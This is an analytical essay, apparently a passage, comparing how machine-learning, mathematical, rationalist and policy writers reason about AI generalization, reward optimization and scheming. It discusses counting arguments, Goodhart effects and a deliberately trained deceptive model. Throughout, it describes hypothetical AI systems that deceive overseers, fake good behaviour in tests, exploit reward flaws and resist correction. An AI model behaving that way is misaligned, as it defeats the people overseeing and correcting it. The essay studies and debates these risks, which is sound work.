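People in policy usually think of optimizers as people and organizations that already have aims. A new rule changes which actions serve those aims. In the 1970s the psychologist Donald Campbell, who studied how to evaluate social programs, warned that the more officials use a number to make decisions, the more people will corrupt both the number and the activity it is meant to measure. In one of his examples, American police under political pressure to reduce crime had recorded fewer crimes and classified others as less serious.

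The economist Charles Goodhart made a related point about monetary policy in 1975, observing that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government relies on it for control. People now usually state Goodhart's law as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Campbell's law adds that the underlying activity can get worse; for example, a school that drills its pupils for a test may raise their scores while teaching them less.

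The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that if only part of a job can be measured, a strong bonus for that part can draw effort away from the rest, and a fixed salary may be better. Audits and using several measures can also help. These remedies suggest that too much optimization is a management problem, which institutions can reduce but rarely eliminate.

One weakness of the analogy between employees and AI systems is that a bonus gives a new reason to someone who already wants things, whereas reward during training helps determine what a network does in the first place. Someone who thinks of reward as payment could easily miss this difference.

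### Does a trained network pursue its reward?

These pictures conflict over what reinforcement learning produces. An ideal agent whose utility is its reward pursues reward by definition, and an employee pursues a bonus because they want the money, but gradient descent only changes parameters.

Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the "base optimizer". If the trained network itself plans, they call it a "mesa-optimizer". Each optimizer has its own objective, but programmers specify only the base optimizer's. After training, that objective affects the network's actions only through how training has already shaped the network.

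Alignment can be divided into two problems. Outer alignment means giving the training procedure an objective that matches what the programmers intend. Inner alignment means getting the network's own objective to match the one used in training. A machine-learning researcher who thinks only about the training procedure may overlook inner alignment.

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the gap with evolution, which selected organisms for passing on their genes and produced people who sometimes decide not to have children. They warn that the analogy simplifies the real situation and won't hold up under intense scrutiny. They also say they don't know whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for a system to have a coherent objective, a question on which many later arguments about learned optimizers depend.

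Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) starts from how reinforcement learning changes a network. In a simple version of the method he discusses, the update is:

new parameters = old parameters + step size × reward × gradient of the log-probability of the action taken

The last term gives the direction that would make the action more likely. A large reward means a large step in that direction, so the network becomes more likely to take that action in similar situations. The network may never receive the reward as an input. Turner compares the reward to a chisel that shapes the network's thinking.

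Turner asks readers to imagine a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever led to that action, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot becomes clever enough to understand the button, but Turner sees no reason why it would want to press the button. Its training strengthened decisions about trash, and pressing the button would turn it into a robot that cares about buttons, so less trash would get put away.

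Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that this doesn't favor systems that want reward over others, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with the reward. In the mazes with red doors, for example, training would select equally for seeking reward, reaching doors and reaching red things. Similarly, evolution selected for passing on genes without producing organisms that mainly want to pass on their genes.

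Turner also discusses theorems that seem to prove the opposite. One method, value iteration, keeps a table with a value for every possible state and repeatedly passes each state's value back to the states that lead to it. With enough repetitions, it finds the policy that gets the most reward. If taking a certain drug on the other side of the world were extremely rewarding, its value would spread back through the table until the agent set off to get it. But the method must account for every state. A real robot that tried every action would soon destroy itself, and one that avoided the drug would never learn to want it. Turner therefore thinks we can learn little about trained networks from the theorems.

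Turner's essay contains some direct evidence of a tacit prior. He wrote a PhD on the theory of reinforcement learning and says he nevertheless believed that reward was what trained agents try to get. He credits Quintin Pope, another alignment researcher, with challenging his implicit assumptions. He quotes textbooks and surveys that describe agents as maximizing reward, and complains that they offer little or no evidence for this. If his recollection is accurate, he absorbed this belief from the field's ordinary language without really examining it. He changed his mind without changing fields, which suggests that such priors needn't be very durable.

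Other readers thought he had misread the field. One commenter distinguished what the learning algorithm optimizes from what the resulting policy optimizes, and predicted that reinforcement-learning researchers would mostly answer sensibly if asked about each separately. That seems plausible, because "the agent maximizes reward" can be shorthand for the algorithm's purpose, and readers can't tell from a quotation alone which meaning the writer intended. Asking researchers would be a better test than collecting textbook definitions.

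Another objection is that some systems do plan using a reward function. A chess program that searches for winning moves is trying to win in a fairly literal sense. In 2023 Turner added a note restricting the essay to "model-free" methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning through a model of the world. He had also acknowledged from the start that he hadn't analyzed reinforcement learning that begins with a pretrained language model. He now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he believed in 2022. A language model has already read about reward, so it may have thoughts about getting reward that training can strengthen.

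Turner's argument is strongest as a correction to the idea that trained systems pursue reward by definition. Whether a particular system does so is an empirical question, and the answer might change if the system never stops learning. *Two notions of a goal* points out that training and choosing actions are separate processes in a system that stops learning before people use it, but happen at the same time in a continual learner, such as a person.

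### Byrnes and the ruthless agent

The alignment researcher Steven Byrnes thinks mainly about systems that keep learning. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), he argues that artificial superintelligence (ASI) will by default lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its goals, and will be indifferent to whether people live or die. He presents the argument as a conversation with a fictional optimist:

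1. An AI that invents new sciences or builds companies can't be choosing its actions at random, so something must explain how it finds actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. The AI might imitate people, or it might search for actions that bring about what it wants, which Byrnes calls consequentialism.
3. Imitation also copies human decency, but it can't take an AI arbitrarily far beyond what people already know.
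4. Consequentialism can, but it makes an AI ruthless unless programmers find a way to prevent it.

The first step resembles Yudkowsky's thinking about optimization, since it works backward from an improbable achievement to its possible causes. The fourth step relies on experience in machine learning. Byrnes suggests asking people who built reinforcement-learning agents or planning algorithms in the 2010s, and he expects them to say that such systems exploit any loophole in their objective. An agent that starts with "it's good if the human is happy" might drug the human, and one that starts with "it's bad to lie" might learn that it is bad to get caught.

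The optimist objects that nearly all the minds we have seen, human or artificial, are not ruthless. Byrnes replies that language models differ so much from the agents he has in mind that calling both "AI" is no reason to expect similar behavior. They are using different reference classes, the sets of past cases from which they judge a new one. Someone who trained game-playing agents in 2016 and someone who started with chatbots in 2023 could both say they rely on practical experience in machine learning and still have quite different expectations.

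In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes explains why he expects continued learning to make things worse. He imagines an agent with two learning processes, one that improves its knowledge of the world and another that adjusts its desires to better predict reward. If the reward function contains mistakes, the desires gradually come to fit the mistakes too. For instance, when human approval counts as reward, the agent may discover that it can get approval by kidnapping people's families.

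Byrnes doesn't think stopping the second process would work if it were done like ordinary early stopping in machine learning. The agent's desires fit the reward function too well, and the mistakes are in the reward function itself. Stopping early also leaves the agent with desires that depend on the order in which it learned things, and the agent may apply them strangely to situations it never met in training.

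Byrnes and Turner agree on more than their titles suggest, since both think an agent might protect desires it acquired early, as a person might refuse to try cigarettes for fear of becoming addicted. Turner expects those early desires to keep an agent from pursuing reward for its own sake. Byrnes calls this protection real but not inevitable, and he worries more that further learning will overwrite the desires people wanted the agent to keep. They would have reason to make different predictions about the same agent even if they agreed completely about how each update works.

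One reader asked Byrnes why imitation and consequentialism were the only options. Byrnes replied that conventional programming can also do impressive things, but that he would have heard of any other plausible route to superintelligence because many people would be working on it. This is a fairly weak reason in a young field.

Another objection was that people are consequentialist enough to build a civilization, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes agrees, and attributes this to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. He thinks an equivalent for AI probably exists and is trying to find one, so his claim is about what happens if nobody finds one.

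A third critic thought it more than 50% likely that developers could give language models a good character and preserve it through further training. Byrnes doubted this, and to explain why, he imagined millions of language models sealed in a box for thousands of years, inventing new fields of science. They would need some way to decide which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. He believes that whatever test they used would act as an objective and slowly dilute the good behavior they had learned from human writing.

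The critic suggested that character training could continue throughout, and that the models' existing values could guide what they learned, as people's values do. Byrnes answered that character training works because "I will be honest" tends to come before honest statements in human writing, and that this connection may no longer hold once a model has moved far from that writing. He added that a fixed judge wouldn't solve the problem either, because a strong enough learner would find ways to fool it. He acknowledged that the conversation was difficult because nobody has built such a system.

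Another critic argued that if chances to cheat are rare and the penalty is severe, an agent that simply follows the rules may get more reward than a ruthless one that is always looking for exceptions. The critic added that people are good at detecting false friends. Byrnes replied that a clever ruthless agent could copy honest behavior whenever honesty was useful, so training would at best reward honest and ruthless agents equally. He acknowledged that human evolution seems to be a counterexample, but argued that evolution couldn't directly give people a drive to have as many grandchildren as possible, and that people plan too poorly to use such a drive well.

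When someone asked what would change his mind, Byrnes named results that would confuse him, though he added that being confused is weaker than changing his mind. He would definitely be confused if a company skipped pretraining, used only reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, and got an AI that wasn't ruthless. He would probably be confused if a model had so much reinforcement learning that its written reasoning became unreadable, and it still wasn't ruthless. These results are more useful to an opponent than a general statement that optimization is dangerous, because someone could observe them.

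Byrnes is less certain about language models, which he accepts might or might not become severely misaligned under current methods (*sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate*, 2026). Showing that they definitely would requires ruling out every remedy, including fixing training tasks that accidentally reward cheating, limiting reinforcement learning, and paying experts to spend hours judging each answer. He complains that people who work on language models expect future models to learn indefinitely but don't explain how. But his main objection to their position is that language models won't scale to superintelligence. So part of this dispute is about which kind of system will matter, and people who agree about every existing algorithm could still disagree about that.

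### Choosing the best of 16

A small calculation can show how an unstated assumption changes what people expect from optimization. Suppose a developer asks a model for 16 answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Each answer's true value is drawn from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and its score is that value plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution.

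If the developer could measure true value directly, the best of 16 answers would be about 1.77 standard deviations above average. The noisy score is the sum of the value and an error with equal variance, so its standard deviation is √2 times that of the value, and the winning score is on average 1.77 × √2 ≈ 2.50. Value and error contribute equally to this score, so the winner's expected true value is half of it, or about 1.25 standard deviations above average.

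In Yudkowsky's units, an answer 1.77 standard deviations above average corresponds to about 4.7 bits of optimization, and one at 1.25 to about 3.2. The error wastes some of that optimization, but it doesn't make selection harmful, and choosing from more answers would still help.

Now suppose that 1 answer in 100 also exploits a flaw in the scoring, which adds a random bonus unrelated to the answer's true value and much larger than any difference in true value. If any answer exploits the flaw, the one with the largest bonus is selected, and its true value is on average no better than that of an answer picked at random. With n answers, the chance that none exploits the flaw is 0.99^n. The last column is this chance multiplied by the gain with normal errors.

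| Answers to choose from | Gain if true value is measured | Gain with normal errors | Gain with rare, huge errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1.77 | 1.25 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.77 | 0.65 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.29 | about 0 |

If errors are rare but huge, the gain peaks at about 1.08 when the developer chooses among 20 to 25 answers. Choosing among more answers than that makes the result worse, but the score keeps rising, so a developer who looked only at the score would think the method was still improving.

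Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa proved a more general result in 2023. An error is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has a much lighter tail. As the required score rises, the average true value of the answers that reach it falls back to that of an unselected answer. If the errors are normally distributed, that average keeps rising instead.

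*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), which they wrote with Adrià Garriga-Alonso, extends this to reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers often penalize a model for moving too far from its original behavior, hoping to limit the damage from a flawed reward. The paper proves that if the errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, a model can get an arbitrarily high reward despite this penalty and still be no more useful than it was at the start.

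Researchers' backgrounds might affect what tails they expect the error distribution to have. Someone who has spent years averaging out measurement noise may picture a bell curve, while someone who has studied worst cases, or watched game-playing agents exploit bugs, may expect a few enormous errors. Campbell's law suggests a third view, that the error depends on people's behavior and isn't fixed in advance, because people judged by a number work to increase the error. No study cited here shows that researchers' assumptions divide along these lines.

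Measurement can partly settle this disagreement, unlike many others about superintelligence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso examined reward models (networks trained to predict human approval) and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. They warned that other sources of reward might behave differently. Small tests can also mislead. In the example with the scoring flaw, a developer who carefully checked 16 answers would have an 85% chance of finding nothing wrong.

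## Evidence from texts: what each tradition assumes about generalization

No test covers every situation a system will meet, so anyone who relies on tests has to assume something about the untested ones. Machine-learning researchers usually write as if good performance will carry over to new cases, whereas mathematicians want a proof that it will, or at least a stated condition under which it does. Rationalist writers often warn that a system could stay capable in new surroundings while pursuing things its makers never wanted. Policy writers tend to ask what happened with earlier technologies.

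### Machine learning: the held-out test

Machine learning students soon learn to judge a network by its score on held-out examples. If it does well on those, they expect it to do well on new examples from the same source.

They also learn to trust trends. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's loss on held-out text fell by about 5% whenever they doubled its number of parameters, as long as data and computing time weren't in short supply. Someone who has watched such a curve hold for years will probably expect the next model to be a somewhat better version of the last. But the curve measures average success at predicting text, so a model could stay on it and still behave unexpectedly in rare situations.

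Confidence that large networks will generalize is fairly recent. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope recall that researchers once commonly assumed that a model with more parameters than training examples would overfit, fitting those examples but failing on new ones. A popular 2006 textbook argued that infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and almost all of them are useless for predicting new ones. In deep learning practice, however, wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones. Two machine-learning researchers who trained 15 years apart may therefore have learned opposite expectations about large models, and a survey that recorded only their field would miss the difference.

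Recent work explains this success by inductive bias. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025), Chris Mingard and colleagues studied networks that learn yes/no rules. Complicated rules vastly outnumber simple ones, but a network with random parameters is far more likely to compute any particular simple rule than any particular complicated one. The two effects roughly cancel, so such a network has a fair chance of computing a simple rule. Andrew Gordon Wilson similarly argues in *Deep Learning Is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) that a model flexible enough to fit almost anything can still generalize well if it has a mild bias toward simple solutions.

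The simple rule a model learns may not be the one its developers wanted. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to go right even when the coin wasn't there. Researchers call this "goal misgeneralization", a term Ngo objects to. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training rounds fixed the problem. One reader may conclude that varied data is an easy remedy, and another that it helps only if somebody has thought of the right thing to vary. In emergent misalignment, a model generalizes too broadly, and training on a narrow set of flawed examples makes its behavior worse in general.

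### Mathematics: four rules that fit the same data

Suppose a spam filter checks whether a message has a link, whether the sender is known, and whether the text is in capitals. These three yes/no facts make eight kinds of message. A rule labels each kind as spam or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

The filter trains on six of the eight kinds of message. Among these six, messages with links are spam and messages without links aren't. The two missing kinds are messages in capitals from a known sender, with and without a link. Four of the 256 rules fit the training data, because each missing kind could be spam or not.

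If the four rules are equally likely, each unseen kind of message has a 50% chance of being spam. The chance would still be 50% if the six examples had different labels, so the filter has learned nothing about the unseen kinds. In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved a general version of this result, called a "no free lunch" theorem, for learning methods.

Now suppose that each extra bit needed to describe a rule halves its probability, and that the four rules take 3, 8, 9 and 10 bits.

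| Rule | Length | Counted equally | Weighted by simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam if it has a link | 3 bits | 25% | 94.8% |
| The same, but reversed for the unseen kind with a link | 8 bits | 25% | 3.0% |
| The same, but reversed for the unseen kind without a link | 9 bits | 25% | 1.5% |
| The same, but reversed for both unseen kinds | 10 bits | 25% | 0.7% |

Both columns use the same data. The confident prediction comes entirely from the assumption that shorter rules are more likely, and which rules are short depends on the language used to write them. In a language that expresses the fourth rule very briefly, that rule might take 3 bits and the first rule 10, and their probabilities would swap.

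Mathematicians can avoid assigning probabilities to rules if they settle for a worst-case bound. Take a learner that chooses among N rules after seeing m randomly chosen examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples has an error rate on new cases of at most:

[ln N + ln(1/δ)] / m

Belrose and Pope describe a case where this bound is useless. Caballero and colleagues trained a network on 992 of the 100 million possible addition problems with numbers of up to four digits. There are 19,999 possible sums, so there are 19,999^100,000,000 possible rules. With that many rules, the formula gives an upper limit of roughly a million for the error rate, which can't exceed 1 anyway. The network still learned to add numbers that weren't in its training data.

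A variant of the formula replaces ln N with ln 2 times the rule's length in bits, measured in a language fixed in advance. If the network had found a rule that takes 100 bits to describe, its error rate would be at most about 7%, with 95% confidence. So a preference for short rules can turn an empty guarantee into a useful one. But both formulas require new cases to come from the same source as the examples, and neither covers a system that moves from tests into a position of power.

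Someone who learned generalization from such theorems might respond to "it passed every test" by asking why the results should carry over to the next situation. A machine-learning researcher who has seen networks work for years without a useful guarantee might find the question pedantic. These are guesses about readers, but they fit a dispute in which both sides used this kind of mathematics.

### Counting arguments for deceptive AI

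The dispute concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power and pursue other aims later. In a 2023 report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a counting argument for expecting it. A system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well for now would help it achieve nearly all of them. There are therefore "more" schemers than non-schemers that do well in training, so without some further reason we should expect training to produce a schemer.

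Carlsmith preferred a looser version of the argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to end up scheming and still get a high reward, so the possibility deserves serious weight unless someone explains why training would avoid it. He admitted that this wasn't especially principled.

Belrose and Pope answer with a parody, using the same style of argument to reach the false conclusion that training should nearly always produce a network that overfits. A network needs a fairly specific rule to generalize, whereas one that overfits can do almost anything on new cases, so there are "more" networks that overfit. In the addition example, the share of rules fitting the training data that get even half the new problems right is too small for standard mathematical software to calculate. Because real networks do generalize, Belrose and Pope conclude that this style of argument is unsound.

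Networks can represent the bad rules, as Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed by rewarding networks for failing on new cases. The resulting networks got nearly every training case right but did no better than chance on new ones, and many had parameters close to those of a network that scored 98.5% on new cases. Ordinary training passes by these bad solutions without settling on them.

Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities deserve equal probability if there is no reason to favor any of them. Its results depend on how people divide up the possibilities. Dividing them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", for example, would give every event a 50% chance. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) shows the same problem with a classic puzzle by the mathematician Joseph Bertrand. He imagined an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and asked how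 likely a random straight line between two points on the circle is to be longer than a side of the triangle.

- If we choose the line's two ends at random, the answer is 1/3.
- If we choose a random point on a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, the answer is 1/2.
- If we choose the line's midpoint at random from inside the circle, the answer is 1/4.

Each method treats something as equally likely, and "random" doesn't tell us which to use.

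Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI has a separate component for its goal, which training could fill with anything. They expect it to learn many habits that apply in particular situations, which people may later summarize as a goal. Even a system with an explicit objective needn't pursue it generally. They imagine hospital software that uses a language model to generate treatment plans and picks the one a second network rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. Searching through more plans would eventually turn up ones that fool the second network, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but they see no reason it would turn up a plan to blackmail the hospital into canceling all surgery. They put the chance that scheming arises spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

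### What should people count?

Evan Hubinger, who led the paper on learned optimization, replied that Belrose and Pope's parody should have counted programs instead of rules. Many different programs can carry out the same rule, because a short program still carries out the same rule after someone adds bits that do nothing.

Suppose we count ten-bit programs for the spam filter and ignore any bits left over after the rule is complete. The three-bit rule leaves seven bits free, so 2⁷ = 128 programs carry it out. The other three rules have four programs, two programs and one program. Counting all 135 programs equally gives the three-bit rule 128/135 of the weight, or 94.8%, the same as weighting by simplicity did. A counting argument can therefore lead us to predict that a learner will generalize well.

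Hubinger said he had always meant counting parameter settings. A critic pointed to a talk in which Hubinger had said there was essentially only one model of a certain well-behaved type, which would make no sense if he were counting that way. Hubinger answered that a talk gives only a high-level version of an argument. Belrose thought Hubinger's analysis of infinitely long programs had "zero relevance to deep learning". In Belrose's view, the simplicity that matters in real networks comes from how developers set the parameters before training.

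Hubinger accepted counting parameter settings in principle but thought nobody understood them well enough to do it, and one of his critics agreed. Belrose wouldn't have called the correct calculation a counting argument, because it would use the probabilities with which developers actually set the parameters instead of assuming that all settings are equally likely. Part of the dispute came from using "counting" to mean different things, but clearing that up resolved almost none of the disagreement about scheming.

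Deciding whether a schemer is simple is harder. Belrose and Pope note that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little. A schemer has to change its behavior abruptly when a subtle cue suggests it can get away with misbehaving, so they expect training to make schemers less likely. Carlsmith questions this description because a schemer pursues the same goal before and after the cue, and in that sense it hasn't changed. The answer depends on whether one describes the system by its behavior or by its goal, which the spam filter's six examples couldn't have settled either.

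A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay argued that simplicity might even favor schemers. "The goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and a system with the shorter instruction might pursue whatever goal happened to complete it. Any such goal fits the training data if the system is clever enough to behave well for strategic reasons. The commenter accepted that deception takes extra computation, which counts against it, but thought this might matter very little in a system that can already plan well. The commenter added that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if there are other reasons to think that models won't understand their situation and scheme.

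Carlsmith defended his looser version with a story about Bob, who went out to eat in a city with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Knowing nothing about Bob's tastes, you would think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. You then learn that he recently went golfing, though the city has far more movie theaters than golf courses. You now know that he doesn't always choose the more numerous option, but you have learned little about his taste in food. Likewise, Carlsmith thought, it was reasonable to worry about overfitting before anyone had tried large networks, and the discovery that they generalize is relevant to scheming only if the same preference explains both whether networks overfit and whether they scheme.

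Another critic objected to Belrose and Pope's claim that deep learning has a strong bias toward generalizing the way people want. When a network generalizes badly, developers notice, collect more varied data and retrain it, so the record of the networks people end up using partly reflects human correction. This objection applies most clearly to failures that developers can see, and they would not see anything to correct in a model that schemed successfully.

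Hubinger also cited an experiment in which his team trained models to reason deceptively and then gave them ordinary safety training. The safety training removed the deceptive reasoning from small models but not from large ones. A critic replied that the team had put the deception there on purpose, so the result was little evidence about whether deception would arise as a means to some other goal, or whether training would remove it if it did.

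The argument continued in 2026 with *Counting arguments in AI safety*, which compares claims about the space of possible goals to a map that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, because any simplified picture of an AI's mind can distort proportions. In the discussion below it, a critic argued that almost any reasonable way of choosing minds at random would make friendly ones rare, and compared the danger to a suspicious mole, which is worrying even before a doctor has tested it. The writer replied that hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet mice have legs because natural selection made them useful. The writer agreed that counting gives some evidence, but thought it should count for less the further it is from how developers train real systems. That seems right, because counting is useful in near-total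 ignorance, but even modest knowledge of the training process should soon matter more.

### Rationalist writing: evolution and ice cream

The best-known argument about generalization in rationalist writing starts with the same analogy to evolution that Hubinger and colleagues used. Natural selection gave people desires, such as for sex and rich food, that helped spread their genes in the environment where they evolved. People later invented contraception and ice cream, which combines sugar, salt and fat in a way that nothing in that environment did. Yudkowsky concludes that optimizing a system for one thing can make it want something else.

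The analogy assumes that abilities carry over to new environments. People who moved into cities were still skilled enough to build ice-cream factories, even as the connection between their desires and reproduction weakened. If AI is similar, good performance on new tasks won't be evidence of good aims, and someone who accepts the analogy will think a machine-learning researcher who cites such performance has missed the point.

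In 2023 Pope, who put the chance of doom at around 5%, published a long list of objections to an interview in which Yudkowsky made this case. Pope's main objection is that the analogy confuses two kinds of learning. Evolution changes the genome, which sets up the brain and its rewards much as training code sets up a network. A person's learning is stored in the connections between brain cells, which correspond to a network's parameters, and children don't inherit those connections. Comparing ancient and modern people therefore means comparing two learners who grew up in different surroundings, while developers want to know how a single trained model will act in a new situation. Pope expects two separate learners to differ more than one learner does between situations, so he thinks the analogy makes generalization look less reliable than it is.

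He also argues that evolution couldn't have made people desire genetic fitness, because ancestral humans had no concept of it. He compares this to directing a plane to an airport when you can only choose the shape of its fuselage at takeoff and don't know where the airport is. AI systems, by contrast, will probably have a concept of human values while developers are still training them.

In Pope's account, people ate ice cream, their reward circuits responded, and they became more inclined to eat it again. The lesson he draws is to avoid rewarding an AI for bad actions. He concedes that this isn't easy, since developers often use a learned reward function whose exact shape they don't know.

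Pope and Yudkowsky agree about more than this exchange suggests. Pope thinks training a network on an objective almost never makes it want that objective. His examples are language models, which predict text without wanting to, and people, whose brains constantly predict what they are about to see but who don't sit in dark rooms to make the predictions easier. He later said he had overstated the human example. Pope accepts the analogy if it is only meant to show that a system's desires can differ from its training objective. He disagrees with Yudkowsky about what the system will want instead, which he expects to resemble the behavior in its training data.

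Some replies to Belrose and Pope were about outcomes. The two had written that evolution only had to produce creatures that behave the right way in situations they are likely to meet. One commenter responded by citing fertility rates of 0.78 children per woman in South Korea and 1.0 in China. Another added that "likely to meet" can only refer to the environment where selection took place. These replies show that evolved behavior can stop serving reproduction, but they don't answer Pope's point about confusing two kinds of learning.

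The two kinds of learning may not stay separate in future AI. If a system keeps learning after its release, its developers will have chosen its starting point and its rewards, but later experience will shape its goals. The developers' position would then be closer to evolution's, and Byrnes worries about such systems. A reader who summarized Pope's essay similarly concluded that Yudkowsky fears AI unlike today's, while Pope argues from today's AI and expects more advanced versions to be similar. The evolution analogy is weak evidence about a language model that has finished training and somewhat better evidence about a system that keeps learning. Even then, developers could watch the system and correct it, which evolution could not do.

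### Carlsmith on "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the analogy prominent again in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a hostile review, their thesis is that AIs trained by methods like today's will have preferences very different from human ones, and that once these AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The reviewers complain that the book offers metaphors instead of a testable theory. In an online FAQ, Yudkowsky and Soares argue, much as the counting argument does, that an AI would aim at something other than what its developers trained it for because there are many ways to perform well in training.

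Carlsmith takes the book's central worry seriously but finds it less alarming than Yudkowsky and Soares do. Like Pope, he points out that developers can draw on human concepts in a way evolution could not. Language models learn what "honesty" and "helpfulness" mean from human writing early in training. A model might understand these ideas without caring about them, but he thinks learning them early makes them more likely to shape its motives.

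He then appeals to machine learning's record, in which fairly basic training has produced models that behave well in the situations developers trained them on, and fairly well in at least somewhat different ones. He complains that pessimists treat bad behavior, such as the hostile remarks of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behavior as evidence that it is easier. It would be consistent to learn nothing from either, but anyone who learns from the failures should also learn from the successes.

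The objection is fair as a point about probability. If seeing a failure would raise someone's estimate of the danger, seeing no failure has to lower it. The drop can be tiny, though, if they expect even a dangerous model to behave well almost every time.

Carlsmith's other main argument is that safety doesn't require perfect motives. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, and people can trick them with specially altered pictures, but many are reliable enough to use. An AI that takes over and runs the future as it sees fit would need exactly the right values. But an AI that follows instructions and turns down chances to seize power could be safe even with quite strange motives, as long as it behaves that way in the situations it actually meets. He wants developers to build the second kind and use it to help make later systems safe.

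Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better near-term aim, but they expect attempts to build one to fail. Gaining power is useful for nearly any goal, so an AI with imperfect values has a reason to resist people who might change those values. They also stress that developers have to work on AIs too weak to take over, and that their methods must keep working on AIs strong enough to do so. No past success at generalization involved that step. Carlsmith expects them to object that the most important generalization is of a different kind, and he acknowledges that developers must succeed on the first attempt at which failure would be catastrophic.

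He also concedes that the motives of current systems may be quite alien underneath, which would make their behavior harder to predict. An AI might respect a prohibition while finding a harmful way around it, or fake good behavior in tests. He calls it extremely dangerous to rely on AIs that are smarter than people and have strange motives, and would want to move away from doing so quickly. He differs from Yudkowsky and Soares mainly in how far he would trust the existing record to extend to moderately more capable systems. He was about to start a job at Anthropic, which builds such systems, and wrote that he was speaking only for himself.

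### Policy: reasoning from precedent

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat electricity and the internet as guides to AI. They openly assume that patterns from past technologies will hold for AI unless specific evidence suggests otherwise. For nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, electric motors did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganize the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy too.

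Narayanan and Kapoor don't assume that AI will generalize well. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis that the medical software company Epic sold to hospitals. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice. Its inputs included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it had partly relied on doctors who already suspected sepsis. The held-out test didn't reveal this problem because its data contained the same clue as the training data. Narayanan and Kapoor see such failures as one reason organizations adopt AI slowly where mistakes have serious consequences.

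So Narayanan and Kapoor's optimism depends on institutions catching failures in time. They imagine telling a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it important decisions to make. Their main precedent is self-driving cars. Cruise and Uber took more risks than Waymo and lost out, and they believe poor safety was part of the reason.

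This argument works if bad behavior shows up while the stakes are low. A scheming model would behave well at every early stage, so someone who expects scheming would find successful trials much less reassuring. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem. Developers can look inside a model, use other AI systems to help detect deception, and protect what a misbehaving model might attack. These are real advantages, but their value depends on how well the methods work against the most capable models, which we can't learn from the history of electricity.

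The choice of precedent matters too. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast cars with social media, where companies arguably neglected safety and regulators were slow to act. People can usually tell when a car has caused an accident, but researchers still argue about what social media has done to society. Some uses of AI will resemble cars and others will resemble social media. Someone who pictures AI as a self-driving car is more likely to expect people to notice harm and correct it than someone who pictures it as a news feed.

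Narayanan and Kapoor also say that there is no useful reference class for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe. They can still consistently use history to predict how fast businesses will adopt AI, because businesses have adopted many technologies, while an AI catastrophe has never happened. But a critic could reply that if AI is too unusual for us to estimate the risk of catastrophe from past disasters, it may also be too unusual for us to take reassurance from past successes.

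Readers seem to treat these arguments separately. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a later essay from the same institute, Narayanan and Kapoor report that many people find their framework useful for economics but remain unconvinced about safety. A legal scholar writing in Jotwell predicted that "AI as normal technology" could become a catchphrase for "disaffected legal scholars and policy wonks". In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor describe their worldview as almost tautological, and add that contradictory worldviews can each seem so to their holders. A tacit prior would seem similarly self-evident to someone who holds it.

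### Authors and their traditions

Anyone who guessed these writers' backgrounds from their assumptions would make several mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor are computer scientists, but their argument from precedent belongs to the policy tradition. Pope called himself an alignment "insider" and published his objections on the forums where the evolution analogy had spread. Hubinger works with neural networks but defended counting with an argument from mathematics.

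The texts show that newcomers could absorb each assumption through reading. Machine-learning textbooks introduce the held-out test in their early chapters, and readers of LessWrong soon come across the evolution analogy. But Pope read the analogy and rejected it. The texts don't show whether his work with neural networks was the reason, because they don't record what he expected before he began it.

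## Case reports: exchanges in which researchers talked past each other

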